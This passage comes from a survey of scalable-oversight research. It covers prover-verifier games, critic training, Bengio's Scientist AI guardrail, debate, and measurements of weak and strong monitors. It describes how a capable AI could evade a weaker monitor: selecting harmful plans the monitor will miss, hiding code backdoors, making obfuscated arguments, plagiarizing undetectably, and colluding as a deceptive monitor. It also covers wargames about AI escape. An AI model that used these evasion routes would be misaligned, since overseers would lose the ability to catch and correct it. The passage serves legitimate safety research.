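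When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only for correct answers, its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became mostly unintelligible. Contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly. With the prover–verifier game, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly over successive rounds. By the end, those solutions were about as easy to judge as the untrained prover's, and considerably more of them were correct.

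Contractors also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes. Mistakes that got past the small verifier tended to get past people too, which supports using a weak model as a stand-in for a human reader. But Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot study behind this result as potentially flawed. In another version of the game, a single prover was trained only to get a high score from the verifier. The verifier became more robust, but human accuracy didn't change significantly, though this result also came from a potentially flawed pilot.

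The prover that played the game wrote readable solutions but solved about 60% of the problems, while the one trained only for correctness solved about 80% (Kim and Lee, 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*). Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

The experiment also relied on known answers for every training problem, both to teach the verifier which solutions were wrong and to calculate the prover's reward. A weak judge may therefore replace the human reader during training, but training would still need an answer key. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to write checkable maths would also write checkable answers on subjects without an answer key, but they didn't test this.

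#### A replication that splits the work

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax arose because the prover used the same text to work out the answer and to convince the verifier. They suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution.

Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller open models. They trained a solver with 7 billion parameters for correctness alone and then left it unchanged. A translator that started from the same base model learned to rewrite the solver's work, keeping its answer, so that a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters could check it. A sneaky translator tried to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. On 1,024 test problems, the results were:

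| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as in the original game | 22.3% |

The legibility tax appeared again and was larger than in the original experiment. The translator avoided it almost entirely, keeping the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee warn that dividing the work may not be the only reason for the difference. Their single prover could not reason before writing its proof, and this alone might explain much of its low score.

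A translator that always keeps the solver's answer also keeps its wrong answers. To discourage the translator from making wrong answers look right, training penalises it when the solver is wrong and the verifier's score is above average. This again requires knowing the correct answers.

Kim and Lee's experiment reproduced the loss in accuracy but did not test the benefit to human readers, because no people checked the solutions. They observed that the translator's text became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but that doesn't necessarily make its mistakes easier to find.

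Even if readers do benefit, a translated solution lets them check whether the answer is right but doesn't show how the solver found it. Checking the answer is enough for a maths problem, but someone who wants to know why a model recommended a particular treatment would learn only that a good argument for it exists.

### Rewarding the critic for what the generator does next

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic and a generator that cooperate. The critic comments on a piece of writing, the generator revises it, and the critic's reward depends on how the generator uses the comment in its revision. Two methods from 2025, CGI and Critique-RL, had already trained critics partly on how well the generator did after receiving their feedback. The 2026 method extends the idea to essays, stories and research reports,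 which have no answer key.

Kim and colleagues start from the observation that a critique can look good and still be of little use. They gave an 8-billion-parameter generator critiques from a model of its own size and from a 32-billion-parameter model. On a 10-point scale, a judge rated the larger model's critiques 0.13 points higher, but the generator followed them 0.22 points less closely. A 32-billion-parameter generator given the same critiques followed them about one point more closely than the smaller generator did.

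In one example, the smaller critic suggested adding a former rival to a martial-arts story and giving the mentor a stronger role, and the generator made most of the changes. The larger critic recommended reworking the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending together. The judge preferred this critique, but the generator adopted only scattered parts of it.

#### The reward

For each first draft, the critic writes four critiques, and the generator produces a revision for each. A judge, the 120-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-120B, reads the instruction, the draft, the critique and the revision together. It rates whether

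- the critique names a real and important weakness,
- the generator followed the critique,
- the revision improved on the point that the critique raised, and
- the critique and revision stayed true to the original instruction.

The judge then gives a single score from 1 to 10, called TAISCORE, which becomes the critic's reward. All four critiques concern the same draft and go to the same generator, so differences in score come mostly from the critiques.

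This reduces the reward for some bad complaints. The critic should get little credit for a vague complaint when the revision happens to improve elsewhere, and it gets little for a demand the generator can't meet. But this also encourages the critic to make easy requests, so the judge has to recognise when the critic has named a minor weakness because it is simple to fix.

The generator then learns from revisions that improved on the draft, as judged by gpt-oss-120B without seeing the critiques. In co-training, the two models take turns for three rounds. The table shows scores for the generator's writing and for its research reports, where the measure is the share of key points from a reference list that the report supports:

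| Source of the critiques | Writing | Key points covered |
|---|---|---|
| Generator before training | 72.3 | 71.9% |
| Untrained critic, 120 billion parameters | 75.4 | 73.5% |
| 8-billion critic rewarded for good-looking critiques | 75.2 | 74.2% |
| 8-billion critic rewarded for better revisions | 75.6 | 74.4% |
| 8-billion critic rewarded with TAISCORE | 76.0 | 75.2% |
| The same, with co-training | 76.7 | 76.1% |

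The small trained critic did better than an untrained one fifteen times its size, and co-training helped further. But the untrained critic accounts for about 70% of the total gain in writing, and the three rewards for the 8-billion-parameter critic differ by less than a point. The reported uncertainty comes from sampling the same trained models three times, so it doesn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

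A separate experiment gives better evidence that the critiques themselves matter. Without further training, the generator improved its drafts by about 1.0 point when told to revise them, whether it received no critique or a generic one. The gain was 0.6 points with critiques that the trained critic had written for other drafts, and 2.8 points with the critiques it had written for the drafts being revised.

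#### Who judged the improvement

Models other than the one that supplied the critic's reward graded the final results. Kim and colleagues also tested whether the reward depended on their choice of judge by having Claude Opus 4.8, a model from a different company, score 800 revisions with the same instructions. When both judges had a preference between two revisions of the same draft, they chose the same one 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This makes it less likely that the critic merely learned one model's quirks, though two models can share a mistaken idea of good writing or a preference for text like their own.

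Three students also compared responses to 50 writing prompts without knowing which method had produced them. The majority preferred the generator trained with TAISCORE to the untrained one on 42 prompts and preferred the untrained one on 3. They also preferred it to the generator trained with the 120-billion-parameter critic, by 35 prompts to 7, and preferred co-training to the version without it, by 36 to 5. People can therefore see the gains, at least in writing that they can compare without special expertise.

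The students saw only the responses, not the critiques. Their votes support the claim that the generator wrote better, but any claim that the critic named real weaknesses depends on gpt-oss-120B's judgement. The critic can earn reward for an invented weakness if the generator makes the requested change and the judge rates the result favourably.

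## Arguments on whether a monitor must be as capable as what it monitors

Several of the critics described so far were smaller than the generators they helped to train, but each had outside help, such as known answers, a validator, reference texts or a stronger judge. A monitor of a deployed generator often has none of these. Researchers disagree about whether a weak monitor can still do its job, partly because they mean different things by a monitor that "matches" its generator.

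### What "matching" can mean

The simplest way to compare a monitor with the model it monitors is by number of parameters, but a smaller monitor can make up for its size by processing more tokens. The computation a model uses is roughly proportional to its parameters multiplied by the tokens it processes, so a monitor with 40 billion parameters that processes 10,000 tokens uses about as much computation as a generator with 400 billion parameters that writes 1,000.

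Training for a task can make up for a lot of pre-training, as it did for CriticGPT, so a monitor's skill at its task depends on both. The monitor's task also differs from the generator's. For example, recognising that a command deletes a company's backups takes less skill than building the backup system.

The two models can also have access to different information. A weak monitor that reads the generator's reasoning may catch problems that a strong monitor would miss if it read only the final output. For example, the reasoning behind a payment request may include a note that the invoice is fake.

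### The case for parity

Suppose a coding agent proposes changing one line in the program that checks passwords. The change is harmless by itself, but combined with a setting the agent changed last week, it lets anyone log in. To detect this, the monitor has to work out how the two changes interact. If the agent can do this and the monitor can't, the monitor will approve the change.

The other argument for parity is that a generator that can predict the monitor's verdicts can select harmful plans the monitor will miss. If a monitor misses one harmful plan in 100 and the generator can't tell which, the monitor stops 99% of the harmful plans the generator proposes. A generator that can tell could think of 100 harmful plans and propose only one that will pass. If the misses are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 will pass. A monitor's recall on ordinary flaws can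 therefore be a poor guide to its recall against such a generator.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has made the best-known argument that a monitor must be as capable as what it monitors. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build an honest AI system to monitor others. He said at the time that a guardrail, his word for a monitor that blocks actions, should be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it controls, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* (2025), which took the remark from The Guardian. He was explaining why donors, governments or AI companies would eventually have to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems.

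He has since qualified this. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he said that a guardrail doesn't need as much computation because it specialises in predicting harm. Later in the same interview, he accepted as "roughly right" the host's estimate that adding an equally capable monitor would double the cost of computation. The two remarks are hard to reconcile. The most plausible reading is that the guardrail must match the agent at foreseeing harm, and that nobody yet knows how large a model this takes.

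Bengio doesn't think it's enough for a guardrail to be as capable as the agent it monitors, either. Every neural network makes mistakes, and an agent that learns from a guardrail's past refusals may find the guardrail's mistakes, much as people find prompts that get past a chatbot's safety training. He calls the fully adversarial case hopeless. His long-term plan is to train the agent and the guardrail together, so that training doesn't push the agent towards actions the guardrail is uncertain about.

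### Scientist AI

The guardrail Bengio has in mind is Scientist AI, which he and his co-authors proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It is a predictor without goals of its own that estimates the probability that a given statement is true. As a monitor, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and the surrounding system would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one.

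Ordinary language models learn to continue text that people wrote, and Bengio suspects that they absorb human drives, such as self-preservation, from it. The training data for Scientist AI would instead separate what people said from what is known to be true. If an author claims that the Earth is flat, the data records that the author made this claim, which is true even though the Earth is round. Measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs count as facts. The predictor has to explain why people said what they did, and one possible explanation is always that the claim is true. This is meant to let users ask whether a claim is true, not just what a person would say about it.

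The predictor's answers should approximate a Bayesian posterior, meaning initial beliefs updated on the evidence. Suppose a monitor assigns a 10% probability to an agent sabotaging a project. The agent then switches off the logs, which is five times as likely under sabotage as under honest work. The odds of sabotage rise from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of about 36%. If the next action would cause harm half the time under sabotage and 1% of the time otherwise, the overall probability of harm is about 19%.

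A more cautious guardrail would use the highest risk that any plausible theory gives, here 50%, instead of this average. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), an earlier paper by Bengio and collaborators, tested both kinds of guardrail in a toy game in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options and can die from a bad choice. The cautious guardrail overestimated the risks and became extremely conservative when it kept many theories, but it usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions when it discarded theories more readily and kept few.

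The experiment also included an idealized guardrail that used the true risks. It allowed almost no deaths at strict thresholds, but many at a threshold of 0.1. Knowing the exact risks doesn't help much if the threshold is lax, since ten actions with a 10% risk each have a 65% chance of causing at least one death.

These results complicate the argument that a monitor must be as capable as the agent. A less capable monitor can still be safe if it detects which actions it can't assess and blocks them. This raises the false alarm rate, and a monitor that blocks most of a capable agent's work won't stay in use for long. A more capable monitor can approve more actions at the same level of risk.

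#### The 2026 safety case

A guardrail of this kind is useful only if it reports its estimates honestly. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that the right kind of training would very rarely produce a dishonest one. They consider harms that a single error is unlikely to cause. To bring about such a harm, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way, typically across many questions. Their main result is a bound:

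probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the bound is one in a billion. If R is one in 100 and C is 50, the bound is one half, which provides little assurance.

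The inequality is a theorem under stated conditions, but Bengio and colleagues support the claim that its right-hand side is small by argument, without measuring R or C. They argue that R is tiny because a random network is very unlikely to make exactly the errors that a long deception requires. They argue that C is modest because training never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause, a property they call consequence invariance.

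One objection is that a system trained to predict accurately might learn to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues reply that each training run uses a fixed dataset, so a predictor gains nothing during training by changing the future. The effects of its answers can enter the data for a later run, but only as further observations to explain.

The guardrail compares the risk of acting with the risk of giving no answer, using log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. Suppose an action carries a 2% risk of harm, compared with 0.1% for giving no answer. Acting then raises the odds of harm about twentyfold and the log-odds by about 3, so a threshold of 2 would block the action, even though a 2% risk may sound low.

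The safety case doesn't cover inputs written to mislead the predictor, or hazards that the training data doesn't reveal. A capable agent that wants approval for a harmful action has an incentive to describe it misleadingly and to choose hazards that the monitor doesn't know about. The argument therefore gives some reason to think that the monitor wouldn't take the agent's side, but much less reason to think that the agent couldn't fool it. Iulian Serban, who directs research and development at LawZero, goes further in its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calling Scientist AI the ideal solution for monitoring the most advanced systems. No experiment yet supports this, and the method for separating facts from claims exists only as a list of requirements.

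#### Criticism

Some critics doubt that a predictor can be clearly distinguished from an agent. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* points out that a model trained only to rate chess moves would become a chess player once someone played the moves it rated highest. Another commenter replies that what training selects for matters more than how people use the result. In this commenter's view, a system rewarded for a company's share price over several years has learned to push the world in some direction, while a system scored only on its answers hasn't. The first commenter agrees that this is a real difference of degree and likes the direction of the work, but expects nearly all the proposed safeguards to fail for systems with superhuman abilities.

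*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a predictor that only observes would fall behind systems that can experiment. It can see that two things occur together, but it often has to intervene to find out which causes the other. Laboratories that let their systems experiment would therefore have systems that are better at science. A reader objects that people's writing already contains a lot of causal knowledge. That knowledge may be enough for a monitor facing familiar dangers, but it would help less against an agent that has discovered something through its own experiments. Restricting the monitor to observation makes it trustworthy, but might also prevent it from being as capable as such an agent.

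The earlier Bayesian paper also proved a bound on harm, and *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft, examines what the bound assumes. The guardrail's theories must include the true theory of the world. If they don't, the bound guarantees nothing, even if one of them is nearly right. Checking this assumption would require knowing that the guardrail's model of the world is adequate, which is much of what people wanted the bound to establish. The draft acknowledges that the paper states this condition openly.

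### Faults that are easier to commit than to detect

Equal capability may not be enough even in ordinary cases. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the informed oversight problem, in which an overseer has to reward an agent without knowing everything the agent knows about its own work. In his example, an agent told to write an original story can plagiarize one from an obscure book. The overseer would have to search a whole library to find the source, which the agent already knows.

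According to Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an overseer that rewards an agent's outputs doesn't have to estimate their true value perfectly, but the agent mustn't be able to predict the errors. If a teacher's marks are randomly too high or too low, students still do best by writing good essays. But if the marks are too high whenever an essay copies from a book the teacher hasn't read, students do best by copying from such books. *Informed oversight* points out that this can happen even when the overseer is smarter than the agent.

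One remedy is to let the overseer see the agent's thought processes as well as its output. An overseer who saw the agent open the book wouldn't need to search the library. But *Informed oversight* notes that this requires the overseer to understand something about how the agent's mind is built. For current language models, the written reasoning is the easiest part to read, but it may leave out things that influenced the output.

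Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes accepting that the overseer will rarely catch the fault and raising the penalty to compensate. Suppose the library has 10,000 books and the overseer compares each story with one book picked at random. If a copied story earns 1 and an original one earns 0.7, the penalty has to satisfy

(1/10,000) × penalty > 0.3

so it must be above 3,000. The overseer needs no great skill, only a list that is sure to contain the source.

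Saunders assumes that such a list exists and that the agent correctly understands the reward scheme. The second assumption is hard to meet with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the rewards it receives. An agent that copied 1,000 stories would have about a 90% chance of never being penalized, so training would keep reinforcing the copying. And if the overseer wrongly accuses an honest agent even once in 10,000 stories, honest work receives the huge penalty as often as copied work does.

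### A theorem about discriminators that are too small

The result that comes closest to a mathematical case for parity concerns GANs. Arora and colleagues asked how much variety a generator needs in order to succeed against a discriminator with p parameters. They imagined a generator that has memorised m real pictures and does nothing but reproduce them, each equally often. With a probability extremely close to 1, no discriminator of that size can score real pictures more than ε higher on average than the generator's, as long as m is at least about

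p / ε²

multiplied by a constant and a factor that grows only logarithmically. Ignoring these factors, a discriminator with 10 million parameters and a tolerance of 0.1 gives a billion pictures. Doubling the discriminator's size roughly doubles the number, and halving the tolerance roughly quadruples it. A billion pictures may be a tiny part of the real variety, which can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data.

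The proof relies on sampling, as an opinion poll does. Any one discriminator's average score over a large random sample of real pictures is close to its average over all of them. A network with p parameters can behave in only a limited number of meaningfully different ways, so one sufficiently large sample gives nearly the right average for every discriminator of that size. Giving the discriminator more real pictures to learn from doesn't help, because its size limits it.

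The theorem assumes that the discriminator's scores affect the contest through a quantity with a limited range, and that a small change in the discriminator's parameters can't change its scores abruptly. The generator must also be able to store the pictures, or at least imitate the mixture, but it can be as simple as a lookup table.

Every picture in this example is real, so the discriminator can't find a fault in any single output. The fault is in the distribution, because the generator leaves out most real pictures. Monitors usually have to judge individual actions, and the theorem doesn't apply to that task, so it doesn't show that small monitors miss bad actions.

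Even for distributions, the limit applies only to discriminators that score one picture at a time. A program far simpler than the discriminator could store the generator's pictures and check for duplicates. It would have an even chance of finding one after about 37,000 pictures, even though the collection contains a billion, because it can compare many outputs with each other. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether a model treats one group of loan applicants worse than another would do better to compare thousands of decisions than to use a larger model to inspect each one.

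Making the discriminator larger can also hurt generalization. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, show that the set of available discriminators must be rich enough to tell different distributions apart, but small enough for training to generalize beyond the sample. An unrestricted discriminator can perfectly distinguish the training pictures from new ones that are just as real, so a generator trained to satisfy it is pushed to reproduce the training pictures. The problem here is that the score on the training pictures no longer reflects the score on the whole distribution, whereas Thanh-Tung and colleagues studied a single discriminator that had trained for too long.

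Zhang and colleagues also found that discriminators with a single neuron can, in principle, tell any two different distributions apart, because two distributions that get the same average score under every setting of the neuron's parameters must be identical. This is compatible with Arora and colleagues' result, in which the generator only has to keep the difference in average scores below ε, not at exactly zero. With a weak discriminator, a very large failing may produce only a very small difference in score, which is hard to notice and gives the generator little to learn from.

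Their guarantee that the contest generalises depends on the size of the discriminator set, not on the size of the generator. "Generalises" has a narrow meaning here, because the same limited discriminators are used to measure success. Still, neither paper gives a rule that the two networks should be the same size.

### When checking is easier than producing

The main argument for weaker monitors is that checking an answer often takes less skill than finding it. For example, finding two smaller numbers whose product is 8,051 by trying each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, since 83 is the first that works. Checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. With numbers hundreds of digits long, a computer can still do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method can find the factors of a well-chosen number in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

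A difference in difficulty between generating an output and checking it helps a monitor only if checking is easier. If the generator multiplies two secret primes and shows only the product, a monitor that has to say whether one of the primes begins with 111 has a harder task than the generator did. Plagiarism is similar, because copying from a known book is easier than finding the book afterwards.

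Developers can sometimes require the generator to supply evidence for the monitor to check. For example, a program can come with a proof that it never divides by zero, and a simple proof checker can confirm the proof without understanding how anyone found it. In the prover–verifier games described earlier, a small verifier was enough to train a larger prover to write checkable solutions, although that training used known answers. Evidence that something is present is often short, but there may be no evidence that nothing is missing in a form a weak monitor can check. A model asked to list its sources, for instance, could leave out the one it plagiarized.

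### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for a weak judge to oversee stronger models. Two models argue for opposite answers and try to expose each other's mistakes, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. The judge only has to recognise a flaw when the opponent points it out, rather than find it in a long argument.

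The paper compares this with problems in the theory of computation. Its judge is limited to polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube. The judge can solve some problems alone, and can also settle problems like factoring if a debater provides a solution to check. If the debate has a polynomial number of turns and both debaters play optimally, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

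Suppose, for example, that two debaters disagree about whether White can force a win from the starting position of a board game. Each player has ten possible moves at every turn, and the game lasts 20 turns, so checking every possible game would require examining 10²⁰ of them. In the debate, the debater who says White can force a win plays White, and the other plays Black. If White can force a win, the first debater has a winning reply to everything Black does, and if not, the second debater can always prevent one. The judge only has to check that the 20 moves were legal and see who won.

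This is a strong result for weak judges, but the debaters have to find the best moves, which may take more computation than any machine has. The judge must also correctly answer the small question that ends the debate, and a person may be biased or confused even about that. The judge can be weak because the opposing debater is strong, so debate still requires capability. If one debater is much better than the other, it may win with the wrong answer, as a grandmaster would beat a beginner from a losing position.

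#### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Assuming optimal play hides another problem, obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater can make a long argument that contains a mistake neither debater knows how to locate.

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a particular 600-digit number is prime. A quick test can prove that it isn't, without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides all the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims must be false, but would have to factor the number to say which one and narrow down that range until the judge can see the factor.

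In this example, the honest debater can still win by showing the judge the quick test, but other questions may have no such test. The dishonest debater then wins if the judge accepts any argument in which the opponent can't locate a flaw, while a judge who rejects all long arguments prevents the honest debater from using them too. The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem by assuming debaters who can find any flaw, however much computation it takes. Without that assumption, equal capability doesn't guarantee that the truth wins, because making up an obfuscated argument can be far easier than refuting it, which is the same imbalance as in plagiarism.

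Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offer a partial answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover can then challenge an estimate, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

If an argument has 1,000 steps that all have to be true, an estimator that suspects a mistake but can't find it might give each step a 99.9% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the argument then has only a 37% chance of being sound. A prover that doesn't know where the mistake is can't easily show that any particular estimate is wrong, so the estimator can avoid accepting the argument without solving the hard problem it contains.

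However, an estimator could use the same small doubts against an honest prover's true claim. The guarantee therefore needs a stability assumption, which is roughly that tiny changes in the probabilities of the steps don't change the conclusion. The 1,000-step argument fails this test, because raising each estimate from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the total from 37% to 90%. With ten steps, the same change raises the total only from 99.0% to 99.9%. Under this assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. It is an open question how many of the claims people care about have stable arguments. The result is also a theorem about idealised debaters, so it doesn't show that trained language models would behave this way.

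### The dilemma of trust

Even if a capable monitor can detect problems that a weak one misses, it may not report them. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, compares the monitor to a prison guard. He argues that today's small monitors will eventually be too weak to oversee powerful agents, but that if developers use the most advanced agents as monitors, the guard may be as deceptive as the prisoner. Adding a second strong monitor to watch the first leaves the problem unsolved, because the second may also be deceptive.

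Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours interview, suggested that a less intelligent monitor might still be preferable if developers built it very differently, because it would be less likely to collude with the agent. Bengio agreed. How much capability to give up for this independence depends on how likely the stronger monitor is to collude. Suppose a strong monitor catches 95% of harmful actions if it is honest and none if it colludes, while a weak but independent monitor catches 60%. The strong monitor catches more on average only if the chance that it is honest is above 0.60 / 0.95, or about 63%.

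Researchers have to estimate the chance of collusion for the cases in which the agent is trying to do harm. If the monitor is a copy of the agent, it is also most likely to share the agent's aims in those cases. A copy might be honest 99% of the time and still collude in most of them. Researchers can measure the difference in recall between monitors by planting harmful actions and counting how many each monitor catches. The chance of collusion is much harder to measure, because a monitor that intended to collude would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test.

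## Measurements of monitors weaker and stronger than the model they watch

Experiments can answer some questions that the arguments about parity leave open, such as how quickly a monitor's success falls as the capability gap grows. In most of these experiments, one model hides a fault, leaks something or argues for a falsehood, and another tries to catch it. The researchers know the truth, so they can check the monitor's verdict. Work on weak-to-strong generalisation differs because the weak model doesn't judge the strong model's work. Instead, developers train the strong model on the weak model's labels and test whether it outperforms the weak model.

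### Rating the monitor and the generator

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had up to 14 models play four games in which a generator tries to get away with something and a monitor tries to stop it. They scored the results with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often each player wins:

P(monitor wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((generator's rating − monitor's rating) / 400))

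With equal Elo ratings, the monitor wins half the time. If the generator is 400 points ahead, the monitor wins 1 game in 11, or 9.1%. If it is 800 points ahead, the monitor wins 1 in 101.

The formula uses ratings for the game itself, and one model's lead over another in general ability isn't always the same size in a particular game. Engels and colleagues therefore gave each model two ratings per game, one as monitor and one as generator. They compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between chatbots' answers.

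They expected the relationship between a model's general rating and its game rating to have three parts. Below some threshold, models can't play the game at all, so a slightly higher general rating doesn't help. Above a second threshold, models already play perfectly and can't improve. Between the two thresholds, the game rating rises in a straight line, whose slope is the number of game points gained per general point.

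This pattern appeared in a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who can bring the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16 is certain to win. Each model wrote a program to play the game. Ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose among the middle ones, and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy.

In the four main games, monitors and generators improved at different rates:

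| Game | What the monitor has to do | Effect of higher general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find the secret killer among them | Both sides improve, the villagers faster |
| Debate | A judge picks the true answer after two models have argued for opposite ones | Judges improve, debaters don't |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault that a secret input triggers in a program | Generators improve quickly, monitors hardly at all |
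| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company in a role-playing game | Monitors improve, generators mostly don't |

All the monitors in a game face the same set of generators, so the monitors' slope also measures the effect of changing only the monitor. By this measure, a more capable monitor helps in Mafia, Debate and Wargames but makes little difference to finding backdoors.

In the backdoor game, attackers appeared to benefit from intelligence while defenders did not, but the attackers' advantage mostly reflects programming skill. To win, a generator had to write a backdoor that worked, left the program passing its usual tests, and escaped the monitor. Stronger generators met the first two conditions more often, but their working backdoors were just as likely to be caught as those of weaker generators. Win rates may therefore rise less steeply with intelligence once every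 generator can write a working backdoor. The game also has no penalty for false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every program would never lose.

The debate result is less general than it looks. Engels and colleagues used only 20 questions from each of four collections, and the judges' ratings also stayed mostly flat on one of them.

### Overseeing a strong model in several steps

Developers could use a trusted weak model to oversee a slightly stronger one, then trust that model to oversee a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

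Suppose the target's general rating is 800 points above the first monitor's, each general point is worth one game point in either role, and a monitor has a 400-point advantage over a generator with the same general rating. In a single step, the target is 800 − 400 = 400 game points ahead, so the monitor succeeds 9.1% of the time. With two steps, each monitor oversees a generator 400 general points above it. This gap cancels the monitor's advantage, so each step succeeds half the time.

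| Steps | Monitor's lead in game points at each step | Success at each step | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 300 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are safer, but each extra step adds another chance of failure, so four steps are best here. The method works only because monitors have an advantage over models of equal ability. Without that advantage, a single step would succeed about 1% of the time, and two steps even less often.

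Engels and colleagues applied this calculation to the lines they fitted for each game. For a target 400 general points above the first monitor, with the best number of steps, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These rates generally fall as the gap widens.

Three of these figures are close to the plain Elo figure of 9.1%, largely by coincidence. The plain figure assumes a gap of 400 game points and a single step. In the actual games, a 400-point general gap becomes a larger or smaller game gap, depending on the slopes and on which side has the advantage at equal ability. If monitors started 200 game points ahead and generators gained only half a game point per general point, a 400-point general gap would leave the two sides level.

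In debate, a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. Debate's 51.7% success rate is therefore barely better than chance, and doesn't show that debate is five times as safe as the alternatives.

The 400-point estimates are also extrapolations, because the general ratings of the models in the study spanned only 274 points, from 1103 for the weakest to 1377 for the strongest, a version of GPT-4o. The calculation assumes that the fitted lines continue without reaching a plateau and that the steps are independent, but the same kind of deception might fool several monitors in a row. The experiments tested only single steps, so no model that had been overseen successfully went on to oversee a stronger one, and losing a game of Mafia doesn't show that a model is trustworthy.

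The fitted slopes are more useful than the percentages. They suggest that the effect of a capability gap depends on the task, and that developers should look for forms of oversight in which the monitor starts with an advantage and gains more from being smarter.

### Faults that one transcript can't reveal

Suppose a customer asks a company's chatbot for the delivery address on file, and the chatbot gives a plausible address that belongs to someone else. No monitor, however capable, can detect this from the conversation alone, because the right address would look just as plausible.

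Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measures how well monitors do between this extreme and leaks that anyone could spot. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks that a monitor blocks and the share of clean conversations that it approves. Tossing a coin gives 50%. For a monitor that reads one conversation,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

TV is the total variation distance between leaking and clean conversations. It is 0 if the two kinds look the same on average and 1 if they never look alike. Suppose half the leaks are obvious and the rest look just like clean conversations, so TV is 0.5. The best monitor blocks the obvious half and approves everything else. It catches 50% of leaks and approves 100% of clean conversations, for a balanced accuracy of 75%.

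Xu controlled TV by choosing what kind of value leaked. Invisible leaks replaced a customer's value with another of the same kind. Obvious leaks gave a value of the wrong kind, such as a blood type when the customer had asked for an address. Nine models acted as monitors, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. When leaks were invisible, they scored about 50%, which is the best possible score. When every leak was obvious, a 20-line program that checked each value against a list of valid ones scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9%. This 39.1-point shortfall is the "oversight gap" in the paper's title, and it ranged from 30 to 49 points across the models.

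Xu found no sign that more capable models had smaller gaps (rank correlation 0.15). With nine models, only a very strong relationship would have been detectable, so a moderate benefit from capability remains possible. Some of the leading models did worst because they gave nearly the same verdict every time.

When Xu added one sentence asking whether the value was of the right kind for the request, the average for seven of the models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of their gap. The same sentence didn't help with invisible leaks, as the formula requires.

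To catch those, a monitor needs something to compare the answer with. The chatbot can run the same request again while another customer's data sits in the shared memory. If the address changes, it probably came from someone else. Xu tested this information with and without an explicit rule for using it:

| What the monitor had | No comparison rule | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 50.5% | 50.4%, when told to imagine a second run |
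| A real second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true stored value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

A monitor needed both the information and the rule. Imagining a second run didn't help, because the models usually repeated the value they had already seen. Their imagined value matched the real second run 1.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible values.

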